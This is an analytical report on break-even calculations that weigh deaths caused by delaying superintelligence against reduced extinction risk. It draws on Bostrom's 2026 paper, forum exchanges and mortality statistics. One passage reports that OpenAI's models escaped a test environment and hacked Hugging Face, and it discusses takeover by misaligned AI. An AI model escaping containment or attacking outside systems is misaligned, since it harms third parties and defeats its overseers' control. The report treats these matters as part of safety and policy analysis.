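# Break-even calculations between deaths from delayed AI and reduced catastrophe risk

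## What is being compared

Advanced AI might cure diseases, relieve poverty and speed up economic growth, and it might also kill everyone. If both are possible, delaying it has a harm and a benefit that can both be counted in lives. People whom the technology could have saved die during the delay, while safety work done in the meantime lowers the chance that everyone dies. A break-even calculation finds the fall in catastrophe risk, in percentage points, at which the benefit of a delay equals its harm. This is called the break-even risk reduction. Someone who expects the delay to reduce risk by more than this has a reason to wait rather than go ahead.

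Catastrophe risk, written P, is the probability that launching advanced AI kills everyone. The AI is usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, including medical research. Launch is the moment when developers deploy it at scale, though treating this as one moment is a simplification. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom grants that the real process may be a continuous series of small advances and deployments, but he expects the reasoning from a single launch to still apply.

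### One choice

Suppose a government controls when an AI system is launched. It can launch now, with a 20% chance that the system kills everyone. Or it can wait two years while researchers make the system safer, and then launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the launch goes well, the medical and economic benefits are the same in either case, but waiting delays them by two years. The percentages are illustrative.

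The largest harm from waiting is the deaths that occur during those two years. Bostrom puts the world's deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. Only some of these count, because a launch could not prevent all of them and new treatments take time to reach patients. Waiting also leaves people in poverty for two more years when faster growth would have lifted them out, and some of them die of it. Everyone else forgoes income too, though each dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor. The last harm comes from background risk, which is the yearly chance of a human catastrophe from causes other than the AI, such as an engineered pandemic. If superintelligence would have helped guard against such catastrophes, waiting leaves people without that protection for two more years.

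Delaying AI has one very large benefit, a lower chance that everyone dies. It also has smaller benefits, such as giving legislators and the public more time to decide how they want AI used, but these are hard to quantify.

### The concepts, in a village of 1,000

The terms are easier to follow if we imagine humanity as a village of 1,000 people facing the choice just described. The village figures are this report's own calculations.

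Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability. Launching now gives a 20% chance of 1,000 deaths, so the expected number of deaths from the launch is 200. Launching at 10% risk reduces it to 100. The actual result would be that either everyone in the village dies or no one does. Some people would therefore not treat a 20% chance of losing the whole village as equal to the certain loss of 200 villagers. They may dislike large gambles in themselves, or think the end of the village is a loss in addition to the deaths.

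The fall from 20% to 10% halves the risk, lowering it by 10 percentage points and expected deaths by 100. A fall from 2% to 1% also halves the risk, but it lowers it by only one percentage point and expected deaths by 10. Break-even results are given in percentage points because the number of lives saved depends on the percentage-point change. Safety research is easier to describe in relative terms. The rate of safety progress is the relative fall in catastrophe risk from each further year of work. At a rate of 30% a year, a risk of 20% falls to 14% after one year and 9.8% after two. At the same rate, a risk of 2% falls to just under 1% after two years. Two people can therefore agree on how fast safety research moves and still disagree about a delay, because they started with different estimates of P.

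The mortality hazard is the chance per year that a living person dies. If it is 1% in the village, about 10 people die in the first year of waiting and slightly fewer in the second, for a total of roughly 20. At a constant hazard, the average remaining life is one divided by the hazard, here 100 years. Real villagers would have fewer years left because real hazards rise with age. The hazard is useful here because everything a successful launch would do for health can be represented as a drop in this one number.

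A head count favors accepting 20 deaths to avoid 100 expected deaths, but it treats the death of a woman of ninety as equal to that of a child and leaves out any longer or better life that a launch might bring. Health economists account for both with the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which is a year of life multiplied by a weight for how good it is. A villager with 40 years left at a weight of 0.8 has 32 QALYs ahead of her. If a successful launch gave her 60 years at a weight of 1, she would have 60 QALYs, and she would lose all of them if she died during the wait. The results depend heavily on the weights, and nobody has observed life after superintelligence, so Bostrom tries several ratios, including one in which a year after launch is worth twice a year before it.

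A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year it is delayed. At 3%, a QALY two years from now counts for about 0.94 of one today, and a QALY a century away for about 0.05. People usually discount later benefits partly because they may not live to enjoy them. Bostrom leaves that reason out of his discount rate because the mortality hazard already covers it. He keeps only pure time preference, which means caring less about something simply because it comes later. Even a modest rate removes most of the value of very long lives, which are a large part of what superintelligence is expected to offer.

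The comparison also depends on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, as used here, only the interests of people who already exist matter, so the catastrophe would mean the loss of 1,000 lives in the village. On the impersonal view, people who may come to exist matter as well. If the village would otherwise have 5,000 descendants, the loss is 6,000 lives, and cutting the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points saves 600 expected lives instead of 100. Counting descendants hardly changes the loss from waiting, because nearly all of them would live after the launch on either schedule. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper and leaves the impersonal one for later work. In 2003, he argued that on the impersonal view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk.

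### Why the question became practical in 2026

Proposals to pause AI date back to at least 2023. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks they made little sense then, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. In 2026 he changed his mind about pausing, as did others.

In July of that year, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Within days, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools the world could use to pace automated AI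 development, because society "may need the option to buy time". They do not specify how much time, or what it would be worth. Their request is narrower than a call for a slowdown, which is how people often describe the letter and how Gold (2026) reported it for CNN in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

The hack also led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

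Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if slowing down gave developers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei's essay is a natural starting point for a break-even calculation because it also addresses the harm of delay. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. However, he does not estimate how much the risk would fall or how many deaths a year or two might add. He also insists that pacing does not mean halting, so a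 year or two of slower progress need not delay every benefit by a year or two.

The actual pauses have been much shorter. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He gave better security for the model's weights and better alignment as the reasons, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continue and that the company will extend the delay if its progress on security by January is too slow. A skeptical blogger points out in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one. He still believes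 there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

A six-week delay at one company does not push back the launch date by six weeks, because competitors go on training and Anthropic may recover some of the time. A two-year delay, as in the example, would require many developers, and probably their governments, to hold back together. That looked unlikely in September, when President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei now wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. On the day of his announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, instead proposed limits on how capable superintelligence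 becomes relative to people. A lasting limit would need a different calculation from a delay, since some of the benefits might never arrive.

Some people doubt that the choice is near at all. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) finds no evidence that AI can sustain its own improvement without human direction, and he regards predictions of extinction as irresponsible. If he is right, both the near-term risk of catastrophe and the deaths from delay are smaller, because a superintelligence that is not coming soon can neither kill everyone soon nor save lives soon.

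### Roulette and surgery

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build. This matters for a break-even calculation because, if the probability were fixed, a delay would remove no risk and could only cause deaths. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risk very small.

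Bostrom objects to several writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone playing Russian roulette is healthy and can put the gun down without losing anything. Even a small chance of a bullet is therefore reason enough to refuse. He instead compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a risk of death that is small on any one day but adds up. The operation might kill him, but if it succeeds, he gains many years in better health. He might also postpone it in the hope of finding a more skilful surgeon, but he would then live longer with the disease.

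The two pictures differ in what happens to those who decline. Bostrom argues that everyone now alive is on course to die within decades, which makes each of us more like the patient than the player. He concludes that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, and his model of how long to wait often favours short delays. But humanity as a whole replaces its members as they die, so from an impersonal view the species may look much more like the healthy player. The patient also consents to his own operation, whereas whoever launches superintelligence takes the risk for everyone, including people who would have refused. The choice between operating now and operating later depends on the chance of dying in surgery and how fast the surgeons are improving, and neither picture provides those numbers.

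### The order of the calculation

The full calculation adds one complication at a time:

1. Set the deaths during a delay against the fall in catastrophe risk, and find the point at which they balance.
2. Work out how many of those deaths a launch would really have prevented.
3. Put a value on the income that people forgo.
4. Convert lost income and continuing poverty into deaths, so that they join the same account.
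5. Estimate how many percentage points of risk the delay removes.
6. Choose the length of the delay by weighing what each further stretch of waiting gains against what it costs.
7. Allow for risk aversion, including the possibility that extra years of life lose value as one has more of them.
8. Decide whose lives count, and over what period.
9. Vary the assumptions to find out which of them decide the answer.

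## The simplest break-even sum

The government in the earlier example can launch today with a 20% risk of catastrophe or in two years with a 10% risk. The simplest comparison is between the shares of people now alive who are expected to survive under each option. This ignores income, the length and quality of lives, and anyone not yet born. Unattributed figures below are this report's own calculations.

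### Deriving the formula

Let *d* be the share of the population that dies each year, and *a* the share of those deaths that a successful launch would prevent. The government can launch now at a risk of P0, or wait *D* years and launch at a risk of P1.

If it launches now, the expected share of survivors is 1 − P0. If it waits, a share *adD* of the population dies in the meantime from causes that AI would have removed, and everyone else then faces the later launch. The expected share of survivors is therefore (1 − *adD*)(1 − P1). Deaths that AI could not have prevented happen on either schedule, and leaving them out of both makes little difference over a few years. The delay breaks even when the two shares are equal:

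1 − P0 = (1 − *adD*)(1 − P1)

The right-hand side multiplies out to 1 − P1 − *adD*(1 − P1). Moving the terms around gives

P0 − P1 = *adD*(1 − P1)

The left side is the fall in risk, and the right side is the break-even risk reduction. That reduction is *adD*, the share of people who die waiting, multiplied by 1 − P1, because someone who dies during the delay might not have survived the later launch. If P1 is 10%, that person has lost a 90% chance of surviving it, so the death counts as nine-tenths of a death.

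A government that knows today's risk but not the later one can write the same condition as P0 − P1 = *adD*(1 − P0)/(1 − *adD*).

### One, two and ten years

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. In a population of 8.2 billion, *d* is therefore about 0.75%. We assume for now that AI would prevent all of these deaths, so *a* is 1. The table gives the break-even risk reduction in percentage points.

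| Delay | Deaths while waiting | P1 close to 0% | P1 = 10% | P1 = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 2 years | 124 million | 1.5 | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.5 | 6.75 | 3.75 |

The government's two-year delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and it needs to cut it by only 1.35 to break even. If the government launches now, 80% of people can expect to survive, compared with 88.7% if it waits. With the same fall in risk, a delay of almost 15 years would break even.

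The same delay is much harder to justify when the initial risk is small. At a P0 of 20%, a two-year delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 6% in relative terms. At a P0 of 2%, it has to remove about three-quarters of the risk. At 1% it cannot break even, because even a perfectly safe launch in two years would come after 1.5% of the population had died. A delay can be worthwhile only if P0 is larger than *adD*.

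Forum writers often round the break-even figure to one percentage point of risk per year of delay. In the comments on Katja Grace's LessWrong post *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Logan Riggs reasons that about 1% of the world dies every year, so delaying AI by a year is worth it only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. He adds that anyone who puts the risk below 1% should not accept even a year of delay.

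The formula assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, replying under the same post, uses a wider definition that covers any takeover by misaligned AI, and he puts the probability of one at 30%. He guesses that for people now alive a takeover would be about as bad as the death of 60% of them, since many might survive it, some in worse conditions than today. If a catastrophe is less deadly, a delay must reduce its probability by more to be justified. If a year of delay is as bad as losing 0.5% of humanity, it must lower the chance of takeover by 0.5 divided by 0.6, or about 0.8 percentage points. This is close to Greenblatt's own estimate that a year's delay would be justified if it cut the takeover risk by a fortieth, or 0.75 percentage points.

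### Barnett's ten-year pause

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) favors faster development but accepts that the answer depends on the length of the delay and how much it reduces risk. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die waiting. Both choices are consistent with the formula, which requires a reduction of about 0.75 points for a one-year delay and about 7.5 for a ten-year delay. However, his figure of nearly a billion deaths is too high, since 620 million people would die in a decade at today's rate.

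Barnett had worked through a ten-year pause more carefully in 2025, in an exchange with a forum commenter who doubted that slowing AI would increase deaths on balance. He assumed a 2% existential risk from AI and a pause that halved it to 1%, which he called optimistic. He took an average of 68 million deaths a year, based on the 63 million reported by Our World in Data, a statistics website, and its projection of 74 million in 2035. He also assumed that AI-driven medicine could have saved all of these people. A ten-year pause would then lead to 680 million deaths, about 8.3% of the world's population, which Barnett compared with the one-percentage-point reduction in AI risk. He described the 8.3% as the chance of dying of aging, although the total includes accidents, infections and every other cause.

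On these inputs, the pause would have to cut catastrophe risk by 8.2 percentage points to break even, which is eight times the reduction it achieves. About 98% of people can expect to survive if AI is launched immediately, compared with about 91% if it is launched after the pause.

Barnett added that a two-year pause would also fail, even if it still cut the risk in half. He did not show the calculation, but his death figures imply 126 to 136 million deaths, or roughly 1.5% to 1.7% of the population. To break even, the pause would have to lower the risk by 1.5 to 1.6 percentage points, but it lowers it by only one. It fails by much less than the ten-year pause, and the result depends on the assumption that AI would save everyone. If AI would have prevented fewer than about six in ten of those deaths, the two-year pause passes. The ten-year pause passes only if AI would have prevented fewer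 than about one in eight.

Barnett's choice of 2% also favored his conclusion. He based it on an old post in which the commenter said that a 1% chance of AI catastrophe in one's lifetime was enough to justify working on the problem. The commenter replied that he had meant this as a lower bound that almost anyone could accept, and that he expected a pause to remove notably more than one percentage point of risk a year. He agreed that pausing would be a mistake if it removed less than about a point a year and future lives had no value. The two therefore accepted nearly the same break-even rule but disagreed about the inputs.

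In the discussion under Grace's post, Barnett estimates a 4% chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years. If that is right, a ten-year pause that removed the whole risk would still not break even. A one-year pause would have to remove about 0.73 percentage points, or a little under a fifth of the risk. He doubts that it would, because he thinks safety research needs the feedback from developing and using the technology.

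The two dangers also fall on different people, which an average over the whole population doesn't show. A catastrophe would kill people of all ages, while those who die during a delay would mostly be old. The commenter was in his mid-twenties and thought that slowing AI was a very good deal for him personally. Barnett answered with American actuarial figures from 2019, in which a typical man of 25 has a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45. That is higher than the commenter had expected, but it is only about 0.2 percentage points a year, so a man of that age who thought only of himself would need less than a third of the risk reduction that the whole population needs to break even. The commenter said he would oppose delay much more if he expected to die of old age within five years, and Barnett asked whether he had any elderly relatives he cared about.

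### A closer case

Barnett's example starts with so little risk for a pause to remove that the outcome is hardly in doubt. The LessWrong post *guys i might be an e acc* starts from a higher risk. Its title refers to effective accelerationism, a movement in favor of faster technological progress. Its writer had mostly agreed with a book calling for a halt to AI, then decided to check the numbers. The writer assumes that AI is 40 years away, that 60 million people die each year in a population of 8 billion, and that a ten-year pause would cut the risk from 10% to 5%.

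Without a pause, 2.4 billion people die before AI arrives and the catastrophe adds 800 million expected deaths, for a total of 3.2 billion. With a pause, 3 billion die before AI arrives and the catastrophe adds 400 million expected deaths, for a total of 3.4 billion. The pause therefore adds 200 million expected deaths. Both totals include the 2.4 billion deaths from the forty-year wait, so the wait doesn't affect the difference.

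The formula gives a slightly smaller loss than the post does, 170 million lives instead of 200 million. The pause needs to remove 7.1 percentage points of risk to break even but removes only 5, and the missing 2.1 points are equivalent to 170 million lives. The post counts the other 30 million twice. It counts all 600 million deaths during the ten years against the pause, but 5% of those people would have died in the later catastrophe if they had lived to see it. The correction does not change the conclusion here, but at a P1 of 50% it would halve the number of deaths counted against the pause.

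A seven-year pause that achieved the same reduction would break even. The writer, who cares much more about people dying than about whether humanity continues after them, does not favor the ten-year pause. This view is tentative because all the inputs are guesses.

One commenter on the post objects that if a pause only postponed a certain extinction by ten years, the post's method would count 600 million extra deaths and no benefit, even though 8 billion people would each gain about ten years of life. The commenter would choose such a pause without hesitation.

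The formula does somewhat better than the post here, because the break-even reduction falls to zero when P1 is 100%. But it still leaves out the value of the ten years lived before the launch, which matters at lower risks too. Suppose that launching AI has a 70% chance of killing everyone and that waiting does not reduce the risk. Expected survival is 30% with an immediate launch and 27.8% with a launch in ten years, because some people die in the meantime. Launching now therefore comes out ahead under the formula, although most people would surely prefer to live out their ordinary lives first. The formula goes wrong because it treats the launch as inevitable and counts only who is alive afterwards. It works best when the delay is short and the risk is small enough that most of what people stand to gain lies after the launch. In other cases, the sum has to include the years lived before the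 launch, as Bostrom's model does.

### Would the rule end humanity within a century?

The LessWrong user habryka raised a different objection to the rounded rule that a year of delay is worthwhile only if it removes at least one percentage point of risk. Commenting in 2025 on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, by So8res, he argued that anyone who follows the rule consistently accepts at least a 1% chance of extinction each year in exchange for faster AI, and would more likely than not cause human extinction within 100 years.

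The arithmetic is correct. If the risk of extinction is a separate 1% each year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of extinction is 63%. The cumulative risk passes 50% in the 69th year. An annual risk of 0.75% would still give a 53% chance of extinction over the century.

Another commenter replied that AI is almost the only case in which people can trade human control of the future for much longer lives. They can make that trade only once, so they run the risk of the launch only once. Suppose that risk is 10% and another year of work would cut it by half a percentage point. This is less than the break-even reduction of about 0.68 points, so under the rule they should launch. Those who survive do not face the 10% chance of death again the following year. Their total risk would pass 63% only if they went through ten such launches.

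This answers the objection if there is one launch, but it does not show that the risk is small. The rule depends only on how fast the risk is falling. If the risk stood at 50% and fell by 0.3 points a year, launching at once would still be best under the rule. Habryka pointed to a similar consequence. He wrote that if AI were going to take more than 50 years, most people now alive would die of aging first, so someone who cared only about them should rush ahead at any extinction risk below 50%. He supported this with a table from ChatGPT that is probably too pessimistic. It puts deaths among people now alive at 0.65 billion within ten years and 2 billion within twenty. That is 135 million deaths a year in the second decade, nearly twice the 74 million that Barnett cites for 2035. More realistic death rates would lengthen the 50 years, but the reasoning would be the same.

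The objection is stronger if AI arrives as a series of increasingly capable systems, each with its own chance of killing everyone, because people would then run the risk repeatedly. Even so, a person who recalculated the break-even point each time would not keep accepting 1%. If the first system succeeded and medicine cut the death rate to a tenth of today's, delaying the next system by a year would lead to a tenth as many deaths, and the break-even reduction would drop from 0.75 percentage points to about 0.075. Only someone who kept using one percentage point after most of the deaths that justified it had stopped would be making the mistake that habryka describes.

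In the remaining case, deaths continue at 1% a year and each new gamble saves only the people who would have died that year. Here the rule does lead to a 63% chance of extinction over the century. But if every gamble is refused and 1% of the people now alive die each year, only 37% of them are left after a hundred years, while accepting every gamble gives a 37% chance that all of them are left. The expected number of survivors is the same, so someone who counts only existing people and does not mind large gambles has no reason to prefer either policy.

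The two policies differ in their effect on everyone else. People who refuse the gambles leave children and grandchildren, while those who accept will probably leave nobody. The objection therefore rests mostly on the value of people who do not yet exist, and anyone who gives them much weight will set the threshold far below 0.75 points a year. Habryka would agree, since he does not think it reasonable to ignore future people, and he concedes that the case for slowing down would look a lot worse if one did.

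The commenter who answered him doubts that the one-point rule would much change what people should do now. The commenter thinks that even someone who followed it would have reason to be far more cautious than the world is likely to be, and that delaying wildly superhuman AI by about ten years would probably make sense. This is more plausible if weaker AI systems, kept under human control, could prevent some of the deaths during those ten years, because the delay would then cause fewer deaths than the 620 million in the table.

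## Counting the deaths a delay would leave unprevented

The break-even figure of 0.75 percentage points a year assumes that about 62 million people die each year and that a successful launch would have saved all of them. The first assumption is close to the truth, but the second is an upper limit, and the real number saved could be much lower. Figures without a source are this report's own calculations.

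### How many people die, and of what

United Nations projections put deaths in 2025 at 63.1 million, or about 173,000 a day, according to StatisticsTimes' *world death and birth rate* (2025). The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates deaths and illness by country, puts deaths in 2023 at 60.1 million, with a margin of about a million either way (Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*). The World Health Organization's fact sheet *The top 10 causes of death* gives 61 million for the same year. Dividing these totals by 8.2 billion people gives a yearly death rate of 0.73% to 0.77%, so the choice of source changes the break-even figure by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

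Most of the 60.1 million people who died were old, but 4.67 million were children under five and another 0.87 million were between 5 and 14. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at age 80 or older by the late 2050s, up from 17% in 1995.

Heart disease caused by narrowed arteries killed about 9.5 million people in 2023, or 16% of all deaths. Strokes killed 6.8 million, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease 3.6 million, lung infections such as pneumonia 2.7 million, and dementia 2.1 million, according to La Opinión's *El mapa de la mortalidad cambia* (2026). Noncommunicable diseases, which do not spread between people, caused 74% of deaths, according to WHO estimates reported in ETV Bharat's *Global Life Expectancy Has Returned Close To Pre-Covid Levels, Says WHO* (2026).

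### What share could AI prevent?

The break-even figure is proportional to the share of deaths that AI would prevent. If AI prevented every death from noncommunicable disease and no others, a year of delay would have to remove 0.56 percentage points of risk instead of 0.75. If it eliminated only the ten leading causes, which make up 54% of deaths, the figure would be 0.41.

The remaining deaths come from infections, complications of pregnancy and birth, poor nutrition, and injuries, including those from violence and war. Medicine can do little for someone who dies at the scene of a car crash. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could also reduce accidents, infections and suicidal depression, so it might prevent some of the non-medical deaths too. But that would take safer roads or fewer wars, and it is harder to say how quickly an AI could achieve those.

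Some people still die from causes we already know how to prevent. According to Nairametrics' *WHO says these 10 diseases claimed 33 million lives in one year* (2026), diarrhoeal diseases killed about 1.5 million people in 2023, although clean water, sanitation, soap and a rotavirus vaccine prevent most cases. AI would prevent these deaths only if it made clean water and vaccines cheaper or made the affected countries richer. Because the deaths result from low income as much as from disease, a full account must avoid counting them under both.

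Habits also limit how many deaths AI could prevent. Global Burden of Disease researchers estimate that lifestyle changes could prevent half of deaths from noncommunicable disease, according to Deseret News (2025). An AI that gave better advice about diet and smoking might not save many of these people, since most have already heard the advice. A drug that protected them whatever they ate would save more.

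A delay also isn't responsible for deaths that ordinary medicine would have prevented in the meantime. Life expectancy at birth rose from 64.6 years in 1990 to 73.8 in 2023, a gain of a little over three months a year, according to ETV Bharat's *People Are Living Longer, But Spending More Years In Poor Health* (2026). This progress makes little difference during a two-year delay, but over twenty years at the same pace it would add more than five years to life expectancy and leave fewer deaths for AI to prevent.

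### Trials and rollout

Even a perfect cure discovered by an AI would take time to save lives. Bostrom points out that many new treatments need extensive clinical trials and then more time to reach patients around the world. For example, effective combination therapy for HIV has existed since 1996. Deaths from HIV and AIDS fell by 62% between 2000 and 2023, according to Nairametrics, which is a major success but still incomplete after more than two decades.

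A slow rollout postpones the additional deaths caused by a delay but doesn't change their number, as long as treatments take equally long to reach patients whenever AI is launched. Suppose they take ten years. If AI is launched today, deaths from the diseases it cures will stop in ten years. If it is launched in two years, they will stop in twelve. The delay leads to two years' worth of additional deaths, in the eleventh and twelfth years from now instead of the first and second.

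The same is true if the treatments spread gradually. Suppose they prevent 10% of deaths in the first year after launch, 20% in the second, and so on up to 100% in the tenth year and every year after. The table shows how a two-year delay changes this schedule.

| Years after the original launch date | Deaths prevented without a delay | Deaths prevented with a two-year delay | Yearly shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
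| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 to 10 | 30% rising to 100% | 10% rising to 80% | 20% |
| 11 | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 12 onward | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The shortfalls add up to two years' worth of deaths, or 124 million people, the same as for an instant rollout.

The lag does change who dies. With a ten-year lag, launching today would not help most people who are now close to death. The delay harms the people who would otherwise have lived just long enough to be treated, many of whom are now in their sixties and seventies.

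The number of deaths changes only if the delay alters the lag. A government could spend the two years expanding trial capacity, building factories and preparing health systems. If this reduced the lag from ten years to nine, the delay would lead to only one year's worth of deaths, or 62 million. But the delay could also leave behind rules that slow the approval of AI-designed drugs, and each year added to the lag would lead to as many deaths as another year of delay.

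This makes forecasts of medical progress less important to the calculation than they appear. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a skeptic might expect it to take thirty. If they agree on the share of deaths that AI will eventually prevent, they should arrive at similar numbers of deaths from a short delay. They would disagree about which people die, how old they are, and how much weight to give losses that far in the future. It is best to vary both the speed of medical progress and the share of deaths prevented.

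### Deaths and years of life

How much a person loses by dying during the delay depends on how much life a launch would have given them.

Bostrom considers a case in which rejuvenation medicine gives everyone the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, which at a constant rate gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Someone who dies just before this medicine arrives loses about 1,400 years whether they are 20 or 80, so the break-even figure stays at 0.75 points.

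The result is very different if AI cures today's diseases but does nothing about aging. An old man whom it saves from a heart attack will die of something else before long. Suppose he gains 15 years. A catastrophe would take far more from the average living person, who has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. It is probably somewhat low, because people who have reached 30 have already survived the dangers of childhood. In years of life, each death during the delay is then only 15/40 as large a loss as a death in the catastrophe, and the break-even figure for a year of delay falls to

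0.75 × 15/40 ≈ 0.28 percentage points

The 15-year figure is only an illustration. A careful estimate would use a life table, which lists how many more years people of each age can expect to live. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to measure the years of life lost to each disease, multiplying the number of deaths at each age by a standard remaining life expectancy for that age.

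Two corrections to the illustration have opposite effects on the break-even figure. First, 15 years is too low for the average loss per death, because some of the dead are children. If a child under five loses about 70 years, a child of 5 to 14 about 65, and everyone else 15, the average is 20. Even this is probably low, since many adults die well before old age. Second, 40 years is too low for the loss per person in a catastrophe, because the survivors of a successful launch would benefit from the cures too. Adding 20 years gives them 60, which is also the life expectancy in the more modest of Bostrom's two cases. With both corrections, the break-even figure is 0.25 points.

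| What a successful launch achieves | Years lost per death while waiting | Years lost per person in a catastrophe | Break-even reduction for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures that add 20 years | 20 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Slower aging that adds 100 years | 100 | 140 | 0.54 |
| The mortality of a healthy 20-year-old | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0.75 |

The figures assume that the risk after the delay is close to zero. They imply that someone who expects AI to defeat aging needs three times as much risk reduction to accept a delay as someone who expects AI only to cure diseases. This difference is larger than any that comes from disputes about the number of deaths, and mortality data can't settle which expectation is right.

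Adjusting for health lowers the figure further, though perhaps not by much. People live to 73.8 on average and spend 63.1 of those years in good health, according to ETV Bharat. If an old man's 15 extra years were weighted at 0.7 and the average living person's 40 years at 0.9, the break-even figure in QALYs would fall from 0.28 points to 0.22. But years of poor health are spread across adult life rather than concentrated at the end, and old people often value their remaining time more highly than others suppose. In a study Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, which implies a weight of at least 0.92.

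### The people now alive get older

The death rate of 0.75% is for a population that gains young people through births. On the person-affecting view, only people alive today count. Nobody joins this group, so a larger share of it dies each year as its members age.

A population's age strongly affects its death rate. Europe has 11.4 deaths per 1,000 people a year and Africa has 7.5, although Europeans live about 15 years longer on average, according to *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED. Europe's rate is higher because 21% of Europeans are 65 or older, compared with 4% of Africans. As today's world population ages, its age mix will come to resemble Europe's and eventually become much older.

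This has only a small effect over ten years. Barnett's total of 680 million deaths already allows for an aging world, but it includes children not yet born. Children under five account for nearly 5 million deaths a year, so perhaps 40 million of the 680 million should be left out. The remaining 640 million are about 7.8% of the people now alive. The ChatGPT table that habryka posted gives about 8%. If AI would have prevented all of these deaths, a ten-year delay would have to remove 7.8 percentage points of risk to break even, rather than 7.5.

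The effect grows with time. About 74 million deaths are projected for 2035. Excluding about 4 million deaths of young children leaves 70 million among the roughly 7.6 billion people alive today who would still be living, or about 0.9% a year. If treatments arrive ten years after launch, the deaths from a one-year delay occur at around this higher rate, so the delay has to reduce catastrophe risk by about 0.9 percentage points instead of 0.75. A long lag therefore makes a delay slightly harder to justify for those who count only existing people.

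The later rows of the ChatGPT table are too pessimistic. They show 49% of people now alive dying within thirty years and 74% within forty, which implies that the average person has only about 31 years left. Bostrom estimates 40 years, but his model spreads the deaths evenly at 2.5% a year, more than three times the current rate. For a delay of a few years that starts soon, the observed rate of about 0.75% a year is a better guide than either the table or Bostrom's model.

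### Weaker AI during the wait

If developers use weaker, controlled AI systems for medical research during the delay, the delay would lead only to the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented and the weaker systems did not. If the weaker systems prevented a quarter as many deaths as superintelligence, a ten-year delay would lead to 465 million deaths instead of 620 million, and the reduction in catastrophe risk needed to break even would fall from 7.5 percentage points to 5.6.

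Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because its discoveries would still have to be tested and rolled out. If mortality changes suddenly around that time, he thinks it is more likely to rise, since the same systems could help people make bioweapons, run swarms of autonomous drones or start a major war. That danger is a good reason not to assume that people would be safer during the delay than they are now.

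The argument about trials is weaker, because superintelligence's treatments may need trials too. Suppose both kinds of treatment take ten years to reach patients, and the launch of superintelligence is delayed by two years. The additional deaths occur in the eleventh and twelfth years. Treatments that weaker AI discovers at the start of the delay would reach patients at the beginning of the eleventh year, in time to prevent some of those deaths. Weaker AI's treatments could arrive too late to help during a short delay only if superintelligence could shorten the ten-year wait, perhaps by predicting a drug's effects so accurately that long trials become unnecessary.

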